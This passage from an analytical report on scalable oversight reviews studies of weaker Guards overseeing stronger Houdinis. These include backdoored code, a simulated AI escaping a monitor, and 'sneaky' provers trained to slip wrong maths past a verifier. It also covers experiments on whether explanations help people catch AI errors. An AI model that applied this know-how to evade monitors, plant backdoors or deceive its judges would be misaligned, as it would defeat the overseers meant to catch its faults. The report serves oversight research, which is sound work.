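The informed oversight problem is qualitative. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how often a weaker AI system can successfully oversee a stronger one. It models oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it.

Each player has an Elo rating, a measure of skill that comes from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's, then

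Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins 50% of the time. One rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

These ratings are specific to a game and a role, so the same model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues had language models play each other in every pairing, then found the ratings that best fit the results. They measured general ability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

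They then propose a curve that converts general ability g into a game rating:

- below a threshold g₁, the rating is constant at E₁, because the player is too weak to play the game properly;
- between g₁ and g₂, the rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁), so each point of general ability adds α points of game rating;
- above g₂, the rating is constant at E₂, because the player can't get any better at the game.

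A toddler playing chess is on the lower plateau, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses are on the upper one. To check the shape of the curve, the researchers asked models to write programs that play a counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings showed both plateaus with a rise between them, and the upper plateau began where models had found the winning strategy. The curve fit the weaker models less well, possibly because Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as a model's ability.

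The slope α determines how much a gap in general ability affects the game. Suppose a Guard is 400 points behind a Houdini in general ability, and Guards and Houdinis of equal ability have equal game ratings. If α is 1 for both, the Guard is also 400 points behind in the game and wins 9% of the time. If α is 0.5 for both, the Guard is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time.

### The four oversight games

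In **Mafia**, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one secret enemy (the Houdini), who eliminates a player each night. Everyone talks and votes during the day. Models with more general ability played both roles better, and their play improved faster as Guards. The experiment covered only this one arrangement of players, and its models were weak by current standards. But a newer model doesn't necessarily play such games well. *hidden role games as a trusted model eval* tested GPT-5-mini in games of this type and found that it understood the rules but missed very simple inferences.

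In **Debate**, two models argue for opposing answers over three rounds and a judge, the Guard, picks a side. The main test used TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, greater capability made little difference in either role.

**Backdoor Code** is closest to the late-fee case. The Houdini alters a working program so that it gives a wrong answer on one input of the Houdini's choice. The program must still pass its original tests, which the Houdini can't see. The Guard must then decide whether the program contains a backdoor. Houdinis improved steeply with general ability, while Guards hardly improved at all.

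Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but the Guard was just as likely to catch a working backdoor written by a strong model as one written by a weak model. A Houdini that failed to produce a working backdoor after several attempts lost the game, so some of the Guards' success came from these failures rather than from detection.

Wargames simulates five months at a fictional AI company, where an AI system tries to escape and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model, the Narrator, decides what happens and who wins. Monitors improved as their general ability rose, while the escaping system's rating stayed roughly constant.

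Engels and colleagues used the fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability. They assumed a chain of several checks wherever that would improve the odds.

| Game | What the Guard sees | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | The players' statements and votes | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
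| Debate | Three rounds of argument | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The program, without comments | Houdinis improve steeply, Guards barely | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Narrator's account of each month | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is far higher than the other results. But if a correct verdict counts as a win for the Guard, it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin to choose between the two sides would be right half the time.

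Wargames has the lowest success rate even though its slopes look favourable. When the Guard's slope is steep, extra ability improves its play a lot, but a Guard well short of the Houdini's ability plays much worse than one that matches it. The researchers recommend designing oversight so that Guards start with an advantage and improve quickly while Houdinis improve slowly. The starting advantage matters most when the available overseer is weak.

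All four estimates also go beyond the data. A forum summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists the models tested, and their Chatbot Arena scores span only 274 points. The estimates for a 400-point gap therefore assume that the fitted curves continue in the same way.

### When a chain of overseers helps

If a Guard can't oversee a much stronger system directly, it might oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee one stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

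The calculation is simplest when each point of general ability adds one point of game rating in both roles. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Let A be the Guard's advantage, meaning how far a Guard's game rating exceeds that of a Houdini with the same general ability. With n equally spaced checks,

chance that all n succeed = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

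More checks make each one easier, because D/n shrinks, but they also create more chances to fail. The balance depends on A. The formula gives these results for three combinations of gap and advantage:

| Gap in general ability (D) | Guard's advantage (A) | 1 check | 2 checks | 3 checks | 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 9% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 200 | 15% | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9% | 41% | 56% | 62% |

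If the Guard has no advantage, its chance of success is below 50% on even the smallest step up, and adding steps multiplies these chances together, which lowers the overall chance. Engels and colleagues prove that a single check is always best in this case, and they found the same in simulations where the Houdini had the advantage. When the Guard has an advantage of 200 points, a second check helps slightly and a third undoes most of the gain. At 600 points, a chain of checks will probably succeed where a single check would probably fail. When the Guard's advantage is very large, the best number of checks is about one for every 174 points of the gap, or nine for a gap of 1,500.

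A chain of checks also only helps if weaker Houdinis are easier to beat. If the Houdini's rating is the same at every level of general ability, the first Guard already faces the full difficulty, and further checks can only lower the overall chance of success.

According to the forum summary, the best number of checks rose with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code. Even with chains of checks, the chance of success fell to nearly zero in all four games when the gap exceeded about 1,000 points.

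The theory also makes the large assumption that a Houdini becomes trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. Catching a backdoor in a model's code shows that the code needs fixing, but it doesn't make the model an honest overseer of the next one. Someone would still have to retrain the model and show that the retraining worked, and none of the games includes this stage.

Even a reliable chain may eventually fail if developers have to use it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if any single failure were permanent. With a 10% chance of failure per use, the chance of still having control falls below half after seven uses. With a 1% chance of failure, this takes 69 uses.

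### Legibility in the game model

The model has no variable for legibility. Each game's rules fix what the Guard can see, and the ratings include the effect of that evidence. The figure for Debate may be higher because the judge reads arguments from both sides, while the Guard in Backdoor Code reads bare code. Differences in the task, the odds of winning by guesswork, or what the Houdini has to do to win could also explain it.

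Backdoor Code comes closest to a test, because the researchers made the programs less legible by removing all comments, the notes in which a programmer explains the code, before the Guard saw them. But the same Guards did not also judge the programs with comments left in, so the experiment did not measure the effect of removing them. The Guards' nearly flat curve therefore has at least two possible explanations. The code may have held too little readable evidence for extra ability to matter, or the backdoors may have been so simple that even weak Guards could find them. The second is plausible, since the researchers say that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person.

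A researcher could add legibility to the model in several ways, which lead to different conclusions about how it interacts with skill. Suppose readable reasoning is worth 200 points of game rating to every Guard. A Guard 400 points behind the Houdini would then win 24% of the time instead of 9%, a gain of 15 percentage points. A Guard 200 points behind would go from 24% to 50%, a gain of 26 points, and one 200 points ahead would go from 76% to 91%, a gain of 15. Measured by win rate, readable reasoning would therefore help more as skill rises among Guards who usually lose, and less as skill rises among those who usually win. Measured by rating, its benefit wouldn't depend on skill, because every Guard would gain the same 200 points.

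Readable reasoning might instead make the Guard's slope steeper, because more able Guards get more out of the same text. Legibility and skill would then be complements on the rating scale too. Or readable reasoning might work like extra general ability, moving the whole curve to the left. It would then help every Guard except those that stayed below the lower threshold or had already reached the upper plateau.

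More evidence may not always help a judge. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* varied the gap in ability and the judge's access to the facts in a toy debate experiment, and found that judges with limited access did worse on average than judges with none.

The single rating also combines two reasons a Guard can lose, which Christiano's problem treats separately. The Guard may be less able than the Houdini, or it may lack a fact the Houdini has. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini knows which input triggers the fault, and the Guard has to find it among a vast number of possible inputs. A more able Guard might search better, while a Guard that knew the input could run the program on it and compare the answer with the correct one. Either change would raise the Guard's rating, but the first requires a better overseer and the second requires better evidence.

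A Guard can also win by flagging programs too readily. A backdoor succeeds only if it gets past the Guard, but the Guard isn't penalized for flagging a sound program. A Guard that flagged everything would therefore win every round and earn an excellent rating. In signal detection terms, the rating combines discriminability with response bias, so a high rating doesn't show whether a Guard would be usable on code that is mostly sound.

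### Whether the ratings apply to real oversight

Skill at these games may have little to do with skill at overseeing a real AI system, an objection that Engels and colleagues largely raise themselves. Their backdoors sit in a single short program, while a real attack might be spread over many files. A model that can role-play an escape may be unable to carry one out. In Debate, they assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. In Wargames, the Narrator is also a language model, and it put the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, into 12% of the games. The flat curve for Houdinis may partly reflect the Narrator's recurring story patterns.

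The researchers answer that the games are proxies for real oversight, and that the method is what should carry over. A developer could measure how quickly overseers and the systems they check improve at a realistic task, fit the curves, and work out how many checks to use. They say the most important next step is to test the framework in more realistic settings, such as the training methods developers already use and simulated environments where a model tries to get around its controls.

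This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does little to support the percentages. The slopes differed so much across the four games that a developer couldn't safely apply one game's result to another task, let alone to a real deployment. The method also depends on knowing who won each game, which is easy when the researchers have the tests and the Houdini has named its trigger. In real oversight, a Houdini that wins leaves a fault nobody has noticed, which would probably be recorded as a success for the Guard.

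## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch AI errors

Experiments can measure how much a readable explanation improves a person's chance of catching an AI's mistake, a question that formal models leave open. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 adults in the United States to solve ten logic problems with help from an AI chatbot. The problems resembled those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their questions and predictions in advance.

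One group saw only the AI's answer to each problem. Another saw the AI's full reasoning and then had to press a button to reveal its answer. The remaining participants saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI got exactly half of them right, and a participant who copied every answer would score 5 out of 10.

| What participants saw | People | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Overestimate | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
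|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 187 | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Full reasoning | 183 | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 |
| Summary | 189 | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 |

People who read the full reasoning solved on average 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only answers. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.99. Summaries had no detectable effect on the score, with an interval from 0.37 fewer problems to 0.23 more. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both full reasoning and summaries would improve scores, but both raised trust without raising accuracy.

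All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and their estimates had little relation to their scores. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative. They rated a right answer higher than a wrong one 56% to 59% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

The researchers did not report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, but the total scores show the net effect of participants' changes. The AI alone scored 5, and a participant gained a point on that score by correcting a wrong answer and lost one by abandoning a right answer. The net gain was 1.18 points for the answer-only group and 0.46 for the full-reasoning group, assuming the chatbot gave participants the same answers it gave when the researchers chose the problems. People who read the full reasoning therefore improved on the AI's score less than half as much, either because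 they corrected fewer of its mistakes or because they abandoned more of its right answers.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the groups saw output from different models. The full reasoning came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, while the summaries and bare answers came from GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning. Both models scored 5 out of 10, but they may have differed in style and in how plausible their mistakes looked. Comparing the summaries with the bare answers avoids this problem.

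### Accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them catch errors. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more will make them more accurate, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. A test of oversight therefore has to measure people's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people catch AI errors on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

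The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Depending on the condition, participants saw the answer alone, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer written afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer. Rejecting a correct answer counted as a false alarm.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ | Criterion |
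|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two using the formulas for discriminability and response bias. Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning is "persuasive but not informative" and makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly as many wrong ones. They seem to have become both better at telling right answers from wrong ones and more reluctant to reject any answer, and the two changes cancelled out for wrong answers.

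People did best when they saw arguments both for and against the answer, catching more wrong answers and rejecting fewer right ones. But each condition includes only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of up to about 14 percentage points between two conditions could easily be chance. All the differences in the share of wrong answers caught are smaller than that.

The one-sided argument shows how overall accuracy can mislead. It raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8 points. When half the AI's answers are right, accuracy rises by about 5 points. If 95% were right and people reacted the same way, accuracy would rise by almost 13 points, and the explanation would look very successful even though it led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

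### Readability ratings and actual performance

Asking people whether an explanation is clear takes much less effort than testing whether it helps them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning about questions on the timing of events. Each person saw five examples of one kind. The researchers also trained four small language models on each kind of reasoning to see which kind produced the most accurate model.

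Training on raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 worked best for three of the four models, but people rated that reasoning the least interpretable. They gave it 3.46 out of 5 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for summaries of the same reasoning and 4.84 for short, correct reasoning generated by a program. They rated the mental demand of the raw reasoning at 4.65 out of 5, compared with 2.31 for the program-generated reasoning. The raw and program-generated reasoning differed by a statistically significant amount on every measure.

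A developer who wants an accurate model may therefore end up with one whose reasoning people dislike reading. But the experiment did not ask anyone to find an error, so the low ratings don't show that R1's reasoning is useless for oversight.

Participants in the entrance-exam experiment also rated R1's raw reasoning the least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer. They called it helpful 56.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument. Yet they judged answers at least as accurately with the raw reasoning.

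When participants found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful reasoning were wrong. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning, and a later step that rewrites it in clear prose could remove that warning.

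### Clinicians given right and wrong advice

Medical experiments test people who make similar judgements for a living. In 2022, 220 physicians at several US institutions diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

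When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, and those who saw the comparison image did so 85.3% of the time. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The 7.5-point difference for right advice is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 2.5-point difference for wrong advice could be. Physicians also agreed with the boxed advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Since every physician saw an explanation, the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with the diagnosis alone.

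The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that included a group without explanations. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

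| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Systematically biased AI | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the AI had used. For the biased AI, these parts showed features plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Even so, the explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped modestly, but most of the harm persisted.

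This resembles the first worked example of detection, c × s, in which an overseer needs both a clue and the skill to recognise it. The clue was on the screen, and the clinicians knew enough medicine to see that bone density doesn't cause pneumonia, but they may not have known how to read the highlighting as evidence about the AI.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each, with either no AI or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

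When the AI gave step-by-step reasoning, radiologists diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They did 7.2 points better than radiologists who received the single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

Some of this gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where its advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. But this restriction also removed many of the cases in which AI support made the most difference. When they analysed all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the results still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

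The radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong advice with step-by-step reasoning than with a single diagnosis. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time with the single diagnosis. With the list of five, they adopted a wrong first suggestion between 63.3% and 80.0% of the time. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses most often when they had seen the step-by-step reasoning. As in the entrance-exam experiment, full reasoning mainly helped people accept right answers.

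Listing alternatives had the opposite effect from what one might expect based on the arguments for and against. Both formats encourage a reader to consider that the AI's preferred answer might be wrong. But arguments against an answer give the reader a specific reason to reject it, while a list of diagnoses offers reasons for each candidate and, if all five are wrong, may draw attention away from the correct diagnosis.

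Explanations can also reduce false alarms. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who received explanations with the AI's advice had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who didn't, a gain of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain must have come from healthy X-rays. The figures imply that radiologists wrongly called about 23% of healthy X-rays diseased with explanations and 32% without. These results don't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

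### Whether expertise changes the benefit

If explanations substitute for expertise, people who know less about a task should gain more from them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared radiologists with physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays. The analysis covered 222 physicians and six cases. Every case came with correct advice, with or without marks on the image showing where the condition was visible.

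The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points for the non-radiologists and 3.4 points for the radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant (p = 0.042, against p = 0.120), which is why the paper's title emphasises non-experts. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't establish that the gains differ. The p-values imply a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +9 points for the 2.3-point difference between them. The data are therefore compatible with legibility and skill being substitutes, being complements, or not interacting.

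Easy cases may also have hidden some of the benefit to radiologists. Accuracy was high overall, and the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably on the one case everyone found difficult. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment can't show whether physicians understood the marks or just agreed with the advice more often.

In the 2022 experiment with boxes and comparison images, 132 of the physicians were radiologists and 88 were not. When the AI's advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes only if its stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. This may be because people with less training readily accept confident, precise advice, while experts need convincing only when the AI's stated confidence is low. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment had little power to detect a similar pattern for wrong advice.

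The entrance-exam experiment more directly compares how accurately people judged AI answers at different levels of knowledge. Before seeing each AI answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. The percentages below are the shares of AI answers they then judged correctly.

| Familiarity with the problem | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument for | Arguments for and against |
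|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Full reasoning added 12 to 14 points for people who didn't know the solution and took away 16 points from people who said they did. This suggests that explanations strongly substitute for knowledge, and even do harm when people already know enough. The pattern is worth testing properly, but these data can't confirm it. The researchers had picked people who were unlikely to know the solutions, so the 16-point drop is probably based on few judgements. People in different conditions also claimed to know the solutions to different problems, and some were surely mistaken about what they knew.

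Summaries gave a 10-point benefit to people who couldn't solve the problem, but only a 4-point benefit to people who might have solved it. Palod and colleagues suggest that people with partial knowledge are especially likely to be persuaded by a succinct explanation. If they are right, the benefit of an explanation doesn't rise or fall steadily with skill, and an experiment that compares only beginners with experts would miss the people most at risk.

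Explanations sometimes give specialists no measurable benefit beyond the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The study was one of only eight, 15.7% of those assessed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

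Many more studies have asked whether AI advice itself helps experts or non-experts more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reports that nine studies found similar gains for both groups, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts. Four of the five studies that measured attitudes found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful than non-experts did. These results concern advice as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations.

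*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026) has the same problem, because physicians received the AI's prediction and explanation together and either could have improved their performance. Ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other physicians predicted whether patients' disease would come under control. With the AI's help, the specialists' sensitivity rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and the other physicians' from 0.77 to 0.90, so the two groups gained almost equally. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports broadly consistent results across the generalist and subspecialist radiologists who worked with GPT-4.

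None of these experiments reliably shows how expertise changes the value of an explanation when the AI is wrong. A trial would need to show each person many more wrong AI answers than most of these did to measure that.

### Why explanations often fail to help

Workload ratings give little support to the simplest proposed reason, overload. In the logic-problem experiment, they were almost the same whether people saw only answers, full reasoning or summaries, at 44, 45 and 46 out of 100. One reader of the full reasoning did call the responses "so incredibly long", and about 10% described them as long, confusing or burdensome. The summary group took the longest, averaging 59 minutes against 51 for full reasoning and 43 for answers only, but its scores were no worse.

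Skimming could reconcile these results. Someone who skips most of a long explanation won't feel overloaded and won't find its errors. The people who rated R1's reasoning as exhausting may have read it more closely because evaluating the text was their only task.

People may also trust a system more simply because it gives an explanation. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no useful content influenced people's trust in a system. In their own experiment, both forms of reasoning made the chatbot seem more interesting and enjoyable. People who enjoyed it more also overestimated their scores more, and once the analysis took enjoyment into account, trust no longer predicted overestimation.

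Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to fluency, arguing that text that is easy and pleasant to follow makes readers feel they have understood the problem. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Participants rated their enjoyment and trust after finishing the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have liked the chatbot more as a result. Enjoyment and trust were also strongly correlated, so their effects are hard to separate.

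In their written comments, 35% of the people who saw full reasoning described using the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries. Only 21% of the full-reasoning group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's. One participant in the summary group checked the AI's reasoning whenever its answer differed from theirs, and kept their own answer if the reasoning didn't persuade them. Oversight requires this kind of checking, but most people didn't report doing it.

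Fernandes and colleagues recommend that interfaces ask people for their own reasoning before showing them the AI's. Their experiment casts some doubt on this, because they added the button that hid the answer so that readers of the full reasoning would form a view first, and that group did worst. However, the AI's reasoning may have influenced those readers before they committed to an answer, so a better test would have people write down an answer before they see anything from the AI.

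Readers may also be unable to check an explanation's claims. A student who can't solve a physics problem usually can't find the false step in someone else's solution either. Palod and colleagues designed their experiment around this situation. They cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations seldom help people and AI do better together than either does alone, because explanations rarely let people verify the answer. On this view, an explanation is useful when checking it is easier than solving the problem. A line number in a program would meet that condition if the reader could run the line, but three paragraphs of plausible physics might not.

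The form of an explanation also affects what a reader can check. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) collected radiologists' experiences with several kinds of explanation for an AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them verify individual lesions but showed too little of how the AI had classified the cancer overall. Radiologists trusted the most in-depth kind the most, and it also took the most mental effort to use. A radiologist with only the lesion view could therefore catch a misplaced lesion but miss a faulty rule for combining lesions into a stage.

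An AI's explanation can help people even when its answer is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) studied lay readers of radiology reports. Some participants started with the wrong answer, as did the AI, but their judgements shifted towards the right one after they saw the AI's explanation. The explanation apparently prompted them to reconsider the case instead of simply deciding whether to trust the AI.

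Finally, people who can judge the output directly may not need an explanation. This would account for the neurosurgeons' tiny gain from heat maps and for the 80% accuracy of students who knew the solution and saw only the AI's answer. It matches the second worked illustration, in which either knowledge or a clear explanation is enough to reveal a fault. But it doesn't account for the clinicians misled by the biased AI. They had been right 73% of the time on their own, so in many cases they must have known enough to reject its advice but not used that knowledge.

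### Whether these results apply to trained reviewers

Participants in the logic-problem and entrance-exam experiments were recruited online, paid a few dollars, and spent about an hour or less on the task. A professional who reviews AI output every day might read more carefully, know where errors tend to occur, and have more to lose by missing one.

The medical experiments answer part of this objection by showing that professional knowledge of a subject doesn't prevent over-reliance. Physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays made the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time, and a biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) likewise reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

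Experience might still make physicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Three-quarters of the physicians in the X-ray experiment were residents, who were still in specialist training. The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and they rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses when they saw its step-by-step reasoning. But the cases and advice differed too much between the two experiments to attribute the difference in results to experience.

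Clinicians are also experts in medicine, not necessarily in how AI systems fail. Those who overlooked the bone-density clue might have caught it after an hour's instruction in what the highlighting meant. These trials didn't compare reviewers with and without such training, so they leave its value almost untested. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 seminar, lists training, workload, motivation and adequate time among the conditions that affect oversight. It proposes evaluating oversight by whether people detect and override wrong outputs, a stricter standard than whether they like or trust an explanation.

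Employers can't safely pick good reviewers by asking them how careful they are. In the logic-problem experiment, people who reported more planning, monitoring and evaluation of their own thinking while using AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more than others (correlation 0.18). Previous experience with the test was no advantage either. The 39 participants who had taken the LSAT solved an average of 5.56 problems, compared with 5.95 for the rest.

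Other differences between these experiments and daily oversight could make real reviewers perform worse. The AI was wrong in roughly 20% to 50% of cases, which gave participants frequent reason to doubt it. A reviewer who sees one fault in a thousand outputs has much less reason to stay alert. The experiments were also too short to detect any loss of skill from long-term AI use. Their AI systems made ordinary mistakes and did not try to hide them from reviewers.

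Real reviewers may have a large advantage over the participants because they can check an answer independently. A participant with a logic problem could consult only the AI, but an engineer reviewing the late-fee patch can change an invoice number and run the program. Fernandes and colleagues propose testing whether this matters by comparing problems whose answers people can verify with a calculator, a program test or a quick search against problems whose answers they can't. If the AI's reasoning improves people's judgement only on the verifiable problems, a developer would do better to give people a way to check each explanation than to make it longer or clearer.

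## Experiments in training models to be checkable and giving judges AI assistance

A developer who wants better oversight can train the model to produce work that is easier to check, or give more help to the person or AI system that checks it. Training carries an extra risk, because a model rewarded for satisfying a judge may learn to get bad work past that judge instead of learning to do clearer work.

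### Training against a weaker verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers and not for clarity. The model became accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging less optimised ones.

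The researchers' alternative is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. Its examples include solutions written by provers in earlier rounds.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that convince it.

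Each round trains the verifier on the wrong solutions that fooled it in the previous round, so the same trick stops working. The sneaky prover took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in later rounds, and its errors became subtler. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but then claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

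Human judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws.

Training the helpful prover to be checkable limited its gain in accuracy to half that of the model trained purely for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover solved 60% of problems, while the model trained for correctness solved 80%.

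Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. Their version of the original method reached only 22.3%, though this figure may be unfairly low because the prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

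They also call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, which is a much weaker requirement than reflecting how the solver reached that answer. Kirchner and colleagues similarly define legibility as letting a reader verify a solution, whatever reasoning produced it. Verifying the solution is enough for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But an overseer who verified the late-fee agent's patch would not learn whether the agent had tried to cheat before producing it.

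### Training on approval

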